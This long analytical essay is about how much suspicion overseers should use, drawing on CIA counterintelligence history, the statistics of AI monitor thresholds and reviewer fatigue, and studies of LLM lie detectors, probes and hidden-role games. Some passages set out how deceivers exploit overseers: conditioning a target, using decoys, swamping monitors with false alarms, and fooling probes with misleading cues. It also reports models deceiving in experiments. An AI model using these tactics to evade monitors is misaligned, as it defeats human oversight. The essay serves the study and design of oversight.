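Axelrod thought that leaders may be most overconfident about predicting their opponents just when the stakes become large. An overseer who has watched an agent complete thousands of routine tasks could make the same mistake when giving it an important one, because the agent's record covers only low-stakes tasks.

We can add stakes to the inspection game to see how far an overseer should go. Suppose that an inspection of either change now finds hidden harm 90% of the time, but one change could do four times as much damage as the other. If p is the probability of inspecting the more dangerous change, the overseer makes the expected damage equal in both places:

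4(1 − 0.9p) = 1 − 0.9(1 − p), so p ≈ 0.87

| How often the overseer inspects the more dangerous change | Expected damage if the harm is there | Expected damage if the harm is in the other change |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.20 | 0.55 |
| 87% | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Always | 0.40 | 1.00 |

The overseer should concentrate on the change that could do more damage, however innocent it looks, but it should still inspect the other change 13% of the time. If it never inspected that change, the deceiver could rely on getting the smaller harm through.

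High stakes don't justify doubting everything. The sociologist Erving Goffman wrote that when enough is at stake, it may seem that nothing should be trusted. Axelrod replied that even then "something has to be trusted".

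## What does constant suspicion cost the overseer?

For several years in the 1960s, part of the CIA trusted almost nothing that came from a Soviet source. It had some reason to be suspicious, since the KGB, the Soviet security service, ran double agents and had recruited spies inside Western governments. The CIA later investigated how this suspicion had affected its work, and the records show some of the harm.

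### Golitsyn and Nosenko

James Angleton led the CIA's counterintelligence staff, which looked for enemy spies and deception, until the agency forced him out in 1974. He relied heavily on Anatoliy Golitsyn, a KGB officer who defected in 1961. Golitsyn described a vast Soviet programme of deception and warned that the KGB would send false defectors to discredit him. Royden (2011) writes in *James J. Angleton, Anatoliy Golitsyn, and the "Monster Plot"* that Angleton came to believe the KGB had high-level spies inside the CIA and was using them to help plant false agents on it. People in the agency often called this theory the Monster Plot.

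Yuri Nosenko, another KGB officer, approached the CIA in Geneva in 1962 and agreed to work for it in Moscow. According to RealClearHistory's *U.S. Spy Who Nearly Made Cold War Hot* (2020), he returned to Geneva in January 1964 and said he was about to be exposed and had to defect. He also said he had seen KGB files showing that the Soviet Union had no part in the murder of President Kennedy two months earlier. Moscow badly wanted Americans to believe this, so CIA officers who already expected a false defector had a reason to doubt him.

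Tennent Bagley, who handled the case, thought Nosenko was a plant, and his division chief, David Murphy, also had doubts. The CIA locked Nosenko up in 1964 and held him for more than three years, but he never confessed. It later freed him and accepted him as genuine.

In 1976 the CIA asked John Hart, a senior officer, to review the affair. The review found that the investigators had mistranslated statements, selectively left out data and deliberately misused the polygraph. After six months, Hart and his colleagues had found little to support the original doubts. They concluded that Nosenko had been genuine from the beginning and that the doubts were "of our own making".

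### When agreement looks like a plot

Bagley called one of his techniques "mirror reading". The reviewers found no definition in thousands of pages by him and his staff, but thought it might have meant taking a defector's statements to imply their opposite.

One of their examples concerns two Soviet diplomats, Vladimir Suslov in New York and Vasiliy Vakhrushev in Paris. Nosenko knew both men and urged the CIA to recruit them. The agency had reliable information from elsewhere that they might be open to an approach, which would normally favour recruiting them. But a memorandum of July 1964 drew the opposite conclusion, citing the fact that Suslov had also come to the division's notice through other sources as support for the suspicion that the KGB was offering him.

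Intelligence officers normally judge a report by whether independent sources confirm it. According to the CIA review, the Monster Plot theory destroyed this method, because if one Soviet plan might be behind every source, no two sources could be assumed independent. This is one way a theory of deception becomes almost impossible to disprove.

A calculation shows how quickly confirmation loses its value. The earlier overseer saw a 10% chance of a plot. Suppose several sources, each right 90% of the time, all report one, but the overseer also sees a 30% chance that a single deceiver controls them all. If one does, the sources always agree, and they report a plot half the time whether or not there is one.

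| Sources reporting a plot | Estimate if the sources are independent | Estimate with a 30% chance of a single controller |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 28% |
| 2 | 90% | 34% |
| 3 | 99% | 33% |

In the right-hand column, a third report adds nothing. Honest sources sometimes disagree by mistake, so perfect agreement makes it look more likely that one controller is behind all the sources. By the third report, the overseer puts the chance of this at 74%.

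This reasoning is sound if the initial 30% is about right, but Hart and his colleagues thought the chance of such a plot had been negligible from the outset. They knew of no case in which the Soviet Union had used an acknowledged Soviet citizen to infiltrate the government of a major non-Communist power. This evidence is relevant but weaker than it sounds, because the record would not include a plant who was never caught.

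### What the CIA lost

The CIA was especially vulnerable to this kind of suspicion because it depended on volunteers. According to the CIA review, almost all the human sources who gave the agency strategic intelligence on the Soviet Union and its allies between 1949 and 1970 had volunteered. An agency that treats volunteers as probable plants risks turning away its best sources.

Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet officer, found American officials so hard to reach that he had to write to President Eisenhower and the Queen. Angleton later alleged that Penkovsky too was spreading disinformation, but other leaders resisted the idea. Penkovsky's information was still valuable in 1976.

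In 1968 the CIA's inspector general criticised the Soviet division's performance over the previous few years and blamed its preoccupation with Nosenko. The division had acquired a reputation for "excessive pessimism", and its papers described Soviet intelligence as "practically never missing a trick". Several senior officers told Hart that the Monster Plot had set the agency's work back a number of years. Hart could not say how many more agents and defectors the agency might otherwise have gained.

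The evidence for these losses is weaker than the review's angry tone suggests. Hart's team did not have time to search most of the files, so it illustrated the damage with two examples, and the public version redacts one of them. In the other, which concerns the two diplomats, the division occasionally tried to follow up Nosenko's suggestions, but the reviewers could not tell how much suspicion had hampered these efforts. Murphy told them he had kept pushing for new cases despite his doubts about Nosenko.

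The search for a Soviet mole inside the CIA also harmed loyal staff. Peter Karlow, for example, had to resign in 1963 because he seemed to fit Golitsyn's description of the mole. Congress later passed a law letting the agency compensate officers whose careers had suffered unfairly.

The affair also affected Heuer, whose warning about alertness drew on the Nosenko case. According to *Remembering Richards J Heuer*, he feared in 1975 that his position in the dispute would prevent his promotion in the operations branch. He considered leaving to do a doctorate, but a neighbour suggested a job in the CIA's analytical branch, where he could work on methods of political analysis. He therefore knew from experience the harm suspicion can do, but he was not a neutral observer.

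### The case against Nosenko

Bagley never accepted the agency's verdict. In a review of Bagley's book *Spy Wars*, Goulden (2007) reports that Bagley argued his case strongly and was still bitter about losing the internal debate. David Ignatius, in a review quoted by Robert Amsterdam, writes that the book should reopen the case. He finds strong evidence that Nosenko lied about who he was, that he could not have reviewed the KGB's file on Kennedy's assassin, and that he gave a false account of how the KGB had caught two CIA agents in Moscow.

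Even people who thought Nosenko was useful had to explain his false statements. Volodarsky and Gordievsky write that he supplied high-grade intelligence together with apparent lies and inventions. They also quote Stansfield Turner, a later CIA director, who called him "invaluable" in pursuing counterintelligence leads. His supporters doubted that the KGB would have sacrificed so many of its own spies to make him credible. His critics thought the value of what he gave away only showed how important the deception must be. The argument was still going on when Bagley and Royden appeared on the same panel at a conference on Angleton. Hoffman and Ostermann (2014) published the proceedings in *Moles, Defectors, and Deceptions*.

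RealClearHistory comments that if Nosenko was a plant, the plan succeeded brilliantly, because his case paralysed the CIA's work against the Soviet Union for a dozen years. But the KGB would have gained mainly because the CIA did not believe him. Whether this counts as exploitation in the strict sense depends on what would have happened if the agency had trusted him. It would have accepted some false information, perhaps about Soviet spies in its own ranks, but would probably have kept recruiting. Nobody knows which outcome the KGB would have preferred.

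If Nosenko was genuine, the KGB benefited from the CIA's suspicion without having sent anyone. Whether or not he was, the agency made matters worse by extending its doubts about him to other Soviet sources. It could have kept secrets from him and checked his leads without treating agreement between other sources as grounds for suspicion.

### Ames and the opposite mistake

The best argument for suspicion is the CIA's later failure to catch Aldrich Ames quickly. Ames worked in the agency's Soviet division and began selling secrets to the KGB in the spring of 1985. Over the next two years the agency lost almost all its Soviet sources, and the Soviet Union executed many of them. Investigators began looking for the cause in 1985, but the FBI did not arrest Ames until February 1994.

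Ames made little effort to hide his new wealth. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *An Assessment of the Aldrich H. Ames Espionage Case* (1994) reports that he spent at least $1.4 million over a period in which his take-home pay was about $336,000. In 1989 he paid $540,000 in cash for a house. A colleague reported his spending that November, and an investigator soon found three large cash transactions. The investigator then left for a two-month training course, and nobody took over his work. When he returned, his superiors gave him other leads they thought more urgent.

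The CIA also gave too much weight to weak evidence of innocence. Ames passed polygraph tests in 1986 and 1991. In the second, he at first seemed deceptive when asked about contacts with foreigners, but he passed four days later with a different examiner. Neither examiner had the full results of the background investigation. The team hunting for the mole still became less suspicious of him. After a report from Colombia seemed to confirm that his wife's family was rich, the team set his case aside.

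False leads slowed the search too. In 1991 a joint CIA and FBI team identified 198 employees with access to the lost cases and chose 29 of them, including Ames, for special attention. It then changed its priorities because a CIA officer overseas reported that the KGB had a Soviet-born spy in the agency. The officer had probably made up the story to help his career or earn money. The team did not return to Ames's finances until the spring of 1992. That August it found that his bank deposits matched the dates of his meetings with a Soviet official.

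The agency was suspicious enough in one respect, because Ames was on every investigator's list, but it failed to investigate him quickly. The CIA Inspector General's 1994 report attributes the delay to a shortage of staff and a lack of interest among senior managers. The financial inquiry alone could have identified him at least two years sooner if somebody had worked on it full time.

The report links these weaknesses to Angleton. It says that counterintelligence at the CIA "has not recovered its legitimacy" since his excesses, and that people had come to use the "Angleton Syndrome" as an excuse to play down such work. This link is hard to prove, because Ames began spying more than ten years after Angleton left and many other things went wrong. But it suggests that excessive suspicion can do harm years later, since colleagues who remember a long series of groundless accusations may give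 the next investigators too little help.

The KGB seems to have wanted less suspicion of this kind. The joint team concluded in 1993 that the KGB had tried to draw attention away from the possibility of a mole. A deceiver may benefit when an agency distrusts everyone, but still fear an investigator who checks specific evidence, for example by comparing bank deposits with a diary.

### False alerts before surprise attacks

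Armies can stop trusting warnings much faster than the CIA did, sometimes within months. The CIA's 1980 collection of military engagements lets us compare attacks that followed false alerts with attacks that did not.

| | Engagements | Surprise | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| False alerts came first | 26 | 24 | 92% |
| No false alerts | 198 | 132 | 67% |

If false alerts made no difference, a gap this large would appear by chance less than 1% of the time. Whaley's overlapping figures show the same tendency.

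The obvious explanation is that people stop listening after too many false alarms, but attacks that follow false alerts may also differ from others in ways that make surprise more likely. For instance, an attacker who keeps postponing may cause several false alerts while gaining time to improve his plan. Historians may also look harder for earlier alarms after a humiliating surprise. False alerts can't explain most surprises, since they preceded only 24 of the 156 in the table.

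In most cases the attacker didn't plan the false alarms but benefited from the scepticism they caused, as Germany did when postponing its attack in 1940 discredited accurate informants. An overseer that raises many false alarms can therefore help a deceiver who has never thought about the overseer's psychology.

Israel's experience in 1973 shows how a false alert can affect the next decision. In May, Egypt seemed to be preparing for war. Israeli military intelligence thought an attack unlikely, but the chief of staff, David Elazar, ordered a partial mobilisation, which cost roughly $10 million by common estimates. No attack came. Military intelligence appeared to have been right, and anyone who wanted to call up the reserves again would have to justify the expense.

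Egypt and Syria massed their forces again that autumn, and military intelligence again judged war unlikely. Israel did not begin a general mobilisation until the morning of 6 October, a few hours before the attack. Egypt had also held so many exercises along the Suez Canal that another one seemed routine.

Sadat later wrote that he had staged the May crisis to mislead Israel, but other evidence suggests that he seriously considered attacking then and changed his mind. If so, the May alert may have been a reasonable response to a real danger. A defender who mobilises in time may also persuade the enemy to call off an attack, and the alert will then look like a waste of money. Any overseer will therefore find it hard to count its false alarms correctly, because some of them may have prevented the harm they warned of.

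### Teaching a target what to expect

Sometimes the deceiver plans the repetition. On the night of 17 August 1943, the British sent 597 bombers to attack Peenemünde, a research site on the Baltic coast where Germany was developing the V-2 rocket. On several earlier nights, they had sent small groups of Mosquito bombers towards Berlin by a similar route, which taught the German defenders that aircraft heading that way were usually going to the capital.

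On the night of the real attack, eight Mosquitos flew to Berlin again and drew 203 German fighters there. One Mosquito was lost. All but 26 of the bombers sent to Peenemünde attacked, and 40 were lost. According to a postwar German account, the defenders might have shot down another 160 bombers without the diversion.

Deception planners call this method conditioning. The deceiver repeats a harmless event until the target settles on an explanation for it, then uses the same signs to hide something harmful. The German controllers had learned from earlier, real raids to expect attacks on Berlin. They stayed alert, as the number of fighters over Berlin shows, but they made the mistake of reacting vigorously to the threat they expected.

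Conditioning can work on a target that has grown tired of a signal and ignores it, as Israel largely did with Egyptian exercises. It can also work on a target that still reacts strongly, but in a way the deceiver can predict. Telling the second kind of target to be more vigilant might only have sent more fighters to Berlin.

### When reviewers run out of time

An AI company can have a monitor check far more cases than any intelligence service could handle, but people usually have to investigate what it flags. Suppose AI agents take a million actions, 100 of which are harmful, and reviewers have time to check 10,000 and recognise every harmful action they check. One monitor flags 95% of harmful actions and 1% of harmless ones, while a more suspicious one flags 99% and 5%.

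The first monitor flags 95 harmful actions and 9,999 honest ones, a total of 10,094. If the reviewers choose 10,000 of these flags at random, they will find:

95 × 10,000 / 10,094 ≈ 94 harmful actions

The second monitor flags 99 harmful actions and 49,995 honest ones, a total of 50,094. The reviewers will find:

99 × 10,000 / 50,094 ≈ 20 harmful actions

| Monitor | Harmful actions flagged | Honest actions flagged | Found if reviewers choose flags at random | Found if reviewers open the highest scores first |
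|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% hits, 1% false alarms | 95 | 9,999 | 94 | 95 |
| 99% hits, 5% false alarms | 99 | 49,995 | 20 | 95 |

Both monitors have a discrimination (d′) of about 4.0, so the second is the first with a lower threshold. It flags four more harmful actions, but when reviewers choose which flags to open at random, 80 harmful actions get past them instead of 6, which is exploitation in the strict sense. To find 94 harmful actions among the second monitor's flags, reviewers would have to open about 47,600 of them, nearly five times as many as they have time for.

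As with the support tickets earlier, the lower threshold neither harms nor helps if reviewers open the highest-scoring actions first, since they open the same 10,000 actions either way.

Ranking works this well only if the scores are precise enough. A monitor that answers only yes or no gives reviewers no scores to rank by. Suppose instead that a monitor rounds its scores, so that 20,000 actions share the highest one. About 97 of them will be harmful, but the reviewers can open only half the group, so they will find about 49, which is much better than 20 but far below 95.

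Ranking also doesn't help honest agents if a flag stops their work immediately. The more suspicious monitor would interrupt almost 50,000 harmless actions, five times as many as the first. A language model with a lie bias could do the same even if nobody chose the lower threshold. People whose work the monitor kept interrupting would have good reason to switch it off or ask for a laxer one.

### Reviewers who stop looking

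The calculation assumed that reviewers recognise all the harm they see, but many false alarms are likely to make them worse at recognising it. Security staff call this alert fatigue. It has at least two possible causes, the more familiar being that people get tired or bored and stop reading carefully.

Extra false alarms would affect even a reviewer who never tired, because they make each flagged action less likely to be harmful. About one in 106 actions flagged by the first monitor is harmful, compared with one in 506 for the second, which has a lower threshold for flagging. Suppose a reviewer opens a randomly chosen flag and finds evidence that is 100 times more likely if the action is harmful than if it is honest. The reviewer should then put the chance of harm at 49% with the first monitor, but only 17% with the second. A reviewer who stops any action with at least a 40% chance of being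 harmful would stop the first action and allow the second. Lowering the monitor's threshold can therefore mean that reviewers need stronger evidence before they stop an action.

Anthropic's 2026 test of permission requests in Claude Code is direct evidence that people approve more as they continue reviewing. If the reviewers in the example approved harmful actions at the same rate as the testers, they would stop about 16 of the 94 they opened if they were fresh, and about 5 once they had got into the habit of approving requests.

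Real reviewers might do much better, because their job is to look for harm, whereas the testers were trying to get other work done. The testers had also just seen dozens of harmless requests, which may have bored them or led them to conclude that dangerous ones were very rare, and the test doesn't separate these two causes. Rest breaks could help with boredom, but they would not change a correct belief that nearly every alarm is false.

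## How do AI systems judge when they are looking for deception?

The calculations about reviewers used fixed hit and false alarm rates for a monitor. In experiments, a language model's rates vary widely with what it is judging and the wording of the question. The clearest measurements come from tests in which models judge people, because the experimenters know which people lied.

### Models that judge people

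*The (in)efficacy of AI personas in deception detection experiments* (Markowitz and Levine, 2025) reports twelve studies with gemini-1.5-flash, a Google model from 2024. In one study, the model judged clips of short interrogations in which people denied having cheated. It recognised 85.8% of the lies but only 19.5% of the truths, according to *Can AI tell when someone’s lying?* (Higley, 2025).

The model's hit rate was therefore 85.8% and its false-alarm rate 80.5%, for a discrimination (d′) of about 0.2. The average person in such experiments has about the same d′ but a hit rate of 48%. So the model was no better than people at telling lies from truths, but it had a far lower threshold for calling a statement a lie.

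That threshold would be disastrous where lies are rare. If 99% of the statements were honest, Park and Levine's formula gives:

overall accuracy = (0.195 × 0.99) + (0.858 × 0.01) ≈ 0.20

Among 1,000 such statements, the model would catch about 9 of the 10 lies but wrongly label about 797 of the 990 honest statements as lies. It would be right about 20% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

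Markowitz and Levine also tested a model on longer interviews, which people judge correctly more than 70% of the time. Cohen reports in *Can AI detect when a person is lying* that the model was right about 42.7% of the time, and only 15.9% when lies were as rare as they are in ordinary life. The human results show that the interviews contained useful evidence, so the model seems to have misread it.

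When people talked about their friends, however, the model judged 71.7% of the statements honest and was right 57.7% of the time. Telling it to act as an FBI analyst or a first-year student also changed how often it judged statements honest, but had little effect on its accuracy.

The preprint *The (In)Efficacy of AI Personas in Deception Detection Experiments* describes the model as having a "strong guilt bias" when people deny wrongdoing. Only confessions could show whether the model expects guilt or simply expects lies, as confessions did for the police investigators. The difference matters for oversight because a monitor biased towards guilt might believe an agent that falsely incriminated itself.

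### Warning a model about lies

In *Reasoning Isn't Enough*, Barkett, Long and Thakur (2025) gave eight models 200 hotel reviews, half of them fake, and worded the task in three ways. One version only asked whether the writer was lying or telling the truth, another warned that the text might be deceptive, and a third said that half of the texts were deceptive. The table shows the results for OpenAI's o3, which reasons at length before it answers, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, which does not. The d′ values are calculated from the published accuracies.

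| Model | Wording | Fake reviews caught | Honest reviews flagged | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | Plain question | 59% | 25% | 0.9 |
| o3 | "Might be deceptive" | 75% | 26% | 1.3 |
| o3 | "Half are deceptive" | 60% | 26% | 0.9 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | Plain question | 33% | 8% | 1.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | "Might be deceptive" | 43% | 26% | 0.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | "Half are deceptive" | 50% | 39% | 0.3 |

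The warnings made Haiku flag more reviews, both fake and honest, and it also got worse at telling the two apart. A lower threshold alone would have left d′ at about 1.0. The mild warning seems to have helped o3, which caught more fakes with almost no increase in false alarms. This would fit the idea that suspicion helps when it leads to more careful thought, but the improvement disappeared under the other warning. With only 100 fake and 100 honest reviews, it may have been due to chance.

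Neither model let more fakes through when warned, so the people who wrote the fakes gained nothing. Honest reviewers lost out because Haiku's false-alarm rate rose almost fivefold. All three wordings mention lying, so the comparison has no case in which lying goes unmentioned.

Other models also had strong biases. Across the three wordings, GPT-4.1 judged 91% of the reviews honest and Claude 3.7 Sonnet judged 45% honest, when 50% actually were. A developer who replaced GPT-4.1 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and kept the same instructions would get a much more suspicious monitor.

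Telling a model what deception looks like can have an even larger effect. *Theory-Guided Deception Detection* (2026) gave models material on different psychological theories of lying before they judged statements. The models judged 32.2% of the statements honest when given the verifiability approach, which holds that liars avoid details anyone could check, and 88.1% when given truth-default theory. Accuracy varied much less across theories, from 50.9% to 58.8%.

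Similarly, the descriptions of deception that developers put in a monitor's instructions may largely determine how many agents it accuses but do little to help it identify the deceptive ones.

Asking a model to reason step by step can also reverse its bias. In *What if Deception Cannot be Detected?*, Velutharambath, Sassenberg and Klinger (2025) asked people to argue for statements and recorded whether each writer believed the statement. An argument counted as deceptive if its writer disagreed with the statement, even if the statement was true. Language models given a simple prompt judged most of the arguments honest, and larger models had the same bias. When asked to reason step by step, the models were biased towards judging arguments deceptive.

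Neither approach detected these lies much better than chance. This may have been because the models, in their explanations, treated being factually correct and expressing personal opinions as signs of honesty. Velutharambath and colleagues also found that the usual verbal signs of lying, such as vagueness and fewer first-person pronouns, had almost no relation to deception in their data. An overseer judging such texts would need other evidence, such as what the writer believed before writing.

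### Why monitors of AI are hard to score

Developers of AI monitors also use instructions to adjust how suspicious the monitors are. *Spilling the Beans* (2025) tells a monitor that an assistant isn't suspicious just for using its tools or discussing sensitive subjects where they are relevant. It then asks the monitor to imagine that a human supervisor has discovered something suspicious that the monitor failed to flag. The monitor gives a score from 0 to 100, so reviewers can open the most suspicious cases first.

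Warning an AI judge against both mistakes seems sensible, but developers would need reliably labelled examples to find out whether the warnings help it tell deception from honesty or only make it more or less suspicious. Researchers still lack such examples. In Markowitz and Levine's studies, the researchers knew who had cheated, but nobody can be as sure what an AI system believed or was trying to achieve. Smith and colleagues describe three obstacles to getting reliable labels.

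Deceptive behaviour may be a reflex rather than an attempt to change what someone believes. For example, a dog may whine at the door because whining has got it into the garden before. The dog misleads its owner, but it may have no idea what the owner believes. Seeing whether it gives up when the owner is clearly sceptical would provide a clue. Similarly, a model that researchers have trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice may not be trying to make Alice believe anything. A detector that catches this model might miss one that plans its deceptions, or vice versa.

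Role-play creates another obstacle. Companies train their models to be honest, so researchers often get examples of deception by putting a model in a fictional situation that encourages deception. The model may take this as a request to play a dishonest character. The prompt may also change what the model believes, so an answer that contradicts its earlier statements could be sincere.

Researchers can avoid some of these problems. They can vary a model's situation to see whether its behaviour depends on what the listener believes, or they can look only for statements that the model believes are false. They can also use the model's written reasoning as evidence of intent. Smith and colleagues consider this sound for the models of 2025, but perhaps not for later ones.

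When one language model judges whether another's answers are deceptive, the wording of the judge's instructions affects the labels. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) compares two versions of a judge's prompt. On the same answers from one trained model, the judge labeled 57.5% deceptive with the older prompt and 74.0% with the newer one. For two other models, a person settled the disagreements and agreed with the newer prompt's label in 15 of 27 cases and 12 of 21. The newer prompt therefore looks slightly better, but a researcher who treated the labels from either prompt as the truth could badly misjudge a monitor's hit rate.

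*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) summarises a comparison of monitors that read an agent's whole record at once, in sequence, or in several layers. The method mattered more than how much the monitor was told, and a good method could let a weaker model monitor a stronger agent. The same summary reports that judges do worse when they have to give only a score than when they explain their reasoning first. Written reasoning also seemed to help Claude Code's two-stage check distinguish between cases.

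### Probes that follow the wrong cue

Probes can have similar problems, even though they read a model's activations instead of its words. A probe learns from labelled examples, and it can learn anything that happens to differ between the honest and the dishonest ones. If every dishonest example began with an instruction to lie, for instance, the probe might learn to recognise the instruction.

von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, tested eight probes from earlier research for mistakes of this kind. They had three models play 15 characters who deny established facts, such as a flat-earther and a medieval physician, and collected 8,916 answers. Many of the probes failed to flag the characters' false statements. They did especially badly when the researchers put true and false answers after the same instruction to play the character, so that the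 instruction no longer gave the answer away.

The researchers then built three tests in which truth and a misleading cue pointed in opposite directions:

- **Compliance.** A model has to add 7 and 6 and put the answer in square brackets. The true answer appears in round brackets and the false one in square brackets, so a probe that tracks obedience will prefer the false one.
- **Likelihood.** Earlier examples reward wrong answers, which makes the model more likely to give another wrong answer. A probe that tracks how expected an answer is will take it for the truth.
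- **Persona belief.** The model plays someone who privately believes something false, such as that 7 × 6 = 13. A probe that tracks the character's beliefs will treat the false statement as honest.

All eight probes failed at least one of the three tests. Von Klinski and colleagues then trained a simple probe on examples that included answers conflicting with instructions, and it passed all three. Better training data can therefore stop a probe from relying on known false cues, though it may still rely on others.

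Von Klinski and colleagues also count a model as lying if it contradicts what it would say as an ordinary assistant, even when it is playing a role. Smith and colleagues think it is unclear whether such role-play is deception. A probe that did not flag obvious role-play would fail by von Klinski's standard but might still be useful for catching strategic deception.

An overseer who relies on a false cue can do worse than one who guesses. Suppose that lies are rare and a probe gives them suspicion scores half a standard deviation lower, on average, than honest answers. Reviewers who open the highest-scoring fifth of the cases will find only about 9% of the lies, compared with 20% if they chose the same number of cases at random. Ranking cases by suspicion protects an overseer with a low threshold only if lies tend to score higher than honest answers.

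*The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad, 2025) found similar weaknesses in probes tested on 16 models. Common probes did not reliably carry over between settings, and in some settings they did worse than simply asking the model. The paper also found that models represent statements that are neither true nor false distinctly, so a probe that only outputs true or false will misclassify some of these statements.

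Probes beat a language-model monitor in *Telling FIBS*, which shows that the method can work well, but success in one setting is weak evidence that it will work in another. Overseers can also ask a model about a particular answer instead of reading its activations. *Confidently Deceptive* asked models separately how likely an answer was to be true and how firmly they could defend it. Models tended to give deceptive answers low ratings for truth even when they rated them easy to defend.

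This signal scored up to 0.99 when models were instructed to answer falsely, and up to 0.89 when they deceived without being instructed to. The score is the chance that a randomly chosen deceptive answer looks more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one, so guessing would score 0.5. If the ratings followed bell curves, 0.89 would correspond to a d′ of about 1.7. The signal was weaker for some specially trained models that rated their own false answers as probably true. Also, another language model labeled the uninstructed deceptions, although it largely agreed with human annotators.

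### When looking guilty means being guilty

Hidden-role games avoid the labelling problem because the rules determine who is deceiving whom. In Avalon, a few players secretly belong to an Evil side that tries to sabotage the group's missions. Saad, Zhang and colleagues (*AVCORP*, 2026) used a five-player version with two Evil players and asked models to name both after reading the discussions and results. Randomly picking two of the four possible suspects would be right in one game out of six.

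Claude Opus 5.5 named the pair in 18 of 25 games, GPT-5.6 Sol in 16, Gemini 3.1 Pro in 14 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro in 12. These recent models did far better than chance, whereas gemini-1.5-flash could barely tell lies from truths in the interrogations. Much of the difference probably comes from the evidence, since an Avalon player leaves a record of votes and failed missions that others can compare with what the player says. Language models also wrote the dialogue, and some of the liars were clumsy by design.

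Saad and colleagues also trained a much smaller model, Qwen3-8B, which matched Opus 5.5 with 18 games out of 25. On 20 games between people, it named exactly the right players 35% of the time, up from 20% before training. A further round of training, with a reward that gave partial credit to answers accusing extra players, led detectors to name more players in the human games, and one version's share of exactly right answers fell from 47% to 30%. A training reward can evidently make a monitor more suspicious without any change to its instructions.

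Nobody in this game wants to look guilty, so choosing the most suspicious player is reasonable. *Triadic Werewolf* (Mittal, 2026) tested what happens when a player does want to look guilty.

### The Jester experiment

Mittal's game has ten players, all played by the same language model:

| Role | Players | How the role wins |
|---|---|---|
| Villager | 6 | The group eliminates both Werewolves |
| Doctor | 1 | With the Villagers; protects one player each night |
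| Werewolf | 2 | The Werewolves equal or outnumber the survivors, not counting the Jester |
| Jester | 1 | The others vote it out |

Each night, the Werewolves choose someone to kill. By day, the survivors debate, vote in public and give their reasons. Anyone who received votes can reply before a final vote, and the group expels a player only if a majority agrees. After each statement, every other player rates how suspicious it was.

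If the group expels the Jester, the Jester wins and everyone else loses. Villagers, Werewolves and the Doctor receive instructions not to expel someone merely for looking suspicious, because that player may be the Jester. They know about the trick in advance, much as a wartime officer knew that an enemy might plant documents.

The main experiment used GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Llama-3.3-70B. Each model played ten ordinary games and ten in which the Jester could read lessons the model had written after earlier games. Across all 60 games, the Jester won 55%, the Villagers 37% and the Werewolves 8%.

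The Jester had the same name in every game of a series, so the players might have reacted to the name. Mittal therefore reran the experiment on GPT-4.1 and assigned the roles at random each time. In another set of games, Mittal replaced the Jester with an extra Villager to check whether the model was simply bad at Werewolf.

| GPT-4.1 with roles assigned at random | Villagers won | Werewolves won | Jester won |
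|---|---|---|---|
| No Jester (11 games) | 100% | 0% | – |
| With a Jester | 35% | 8% | 58% |
| With a Jester, in a later count (32 games) | 28% | 9% | 63% |
| With a Jester that had lessons (30 games) | 3% | 3% | 93% |

The two middle rows describe the same condition, and Mittal doesn't explain the small difference between them. Either way, when the game added one player who wanted suspicion, the Villagers went from always winning to usually losing. A gap as large as that between 100% and 35% would appear by chance less than one time in a thousand.

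The Villagers' suspicion was fairly accurate. In the main experiment, average suspicion of the Jester and the Werewolves ranged from 0.65 to 0.81 on a 0-to-1 scale, compared with 0.22 to 0.51 for the Villagers and the Doctor. But the Jester and the Werewolves looked equally suspicious. When Mittal asked DeepSeek-V3.1 to identify the roles from the public record of finished games, it recognised the Jester 25% of the time, the rate expected from guessing among four roles.

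A simple calculation shows how much of the result this explains. Suppose the players can always pick out the three suspicious characters but can't tell them apart, and expel one of the three at random each day. The Villagers win only if they happen to choose both Werewolves before the Jester:

2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3

The Jester wins the other two thirds of the games. This prediction ignores the killings at night but is close to what GPT-4.1 did. Mittal concludes that the models cannot reason about a third party's motives. That may be too harsh on the Villagers, since even a perfect reasoner would struggle if nothing in the discussion distinguished the Jester from a Werewolf. The Villagers also couldn't stop voting, because the Werewolves would go on killing them.

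The Werewolves know which players are Werewolves, so they can infer that any other very suspicious player is either the Jester or an innocent Villager. Despite this information and the warning, GPT-4.1's Werewolves joined the crowd in voting against the Jester on the first day in 60–70% of games in the main experiment, which helped bring about their own defeat. DeepSeek's Werewolves did so in 20–30% of games and Llama's in 30–40%. GPT-4.1 was also the model whose votes most closely followed its suspicion scores.

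In the main experiment, the lessons raised the Jester's win rate from 30% to 70% for DeepSeek and from 40% to 60% for Llama, but lowered it from 70% to 60% for GPT-4.1. GPT-4.1's lessons helped it greatly when the roles were random. Only DeepSeek regularly wrote lessons that distinguished how a Jester would look to different groups of players. A deceiver can evidently get better at using suspicion through practice, at least against opponents who don't also learn from earlier games.

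### How close the Jester comes to real exploitation

The Jester double-bluffs by showing signs of guilt for the other players to act on. It can also plan around their suspicion, which the recorded liars in psychology experiments could not do. This makes the game the closest available test of whether a deceiver can exploit suspicious overseers.

The game meets the strict definition largely because of its rules. The Jester could not win against a group that never expelled anyone, so some suspicion is bound to help it. The experiment also shows that language models often fall for the trick, even when warned. But it varied the opponent, by removing the Jester, and did not vary how suspicious the Villagers were. A more direct test would keep the Jester and compare suspicious Villagers with more trusting ones.

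The Werewolves, the real deceivers, won none of the games without a Jester and 8–9% of the comparable games with one, and those few wins may be due to luck alone. The game is very weak evidence that a decoy protects a hidden deceiver, partly because expelling the Jester ends the game, whereas an overseer who shut down the wrong AI agent would still have to deal with the deceptive one.

An AI agent also seldom gains from being caught by an overseer. The closest parallel in oversight would be someone who wanted a monitor to act against the wrong system, or to raise so many false alarms that people stopped trusting it. Nobody in the game had either aim.

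Mittal also deliberately left out the Seer, a character in the usual game who secretly learns each night whether one player is a Werewolf. Reliable information would have reduced the ambiguity that the experiment needed. Overseers of AI often have a similar source of reliable information, such as server records that an agent can't alter. The Villagers' poor results apply to overseers who have to rely on how everyone behaves in conversation.

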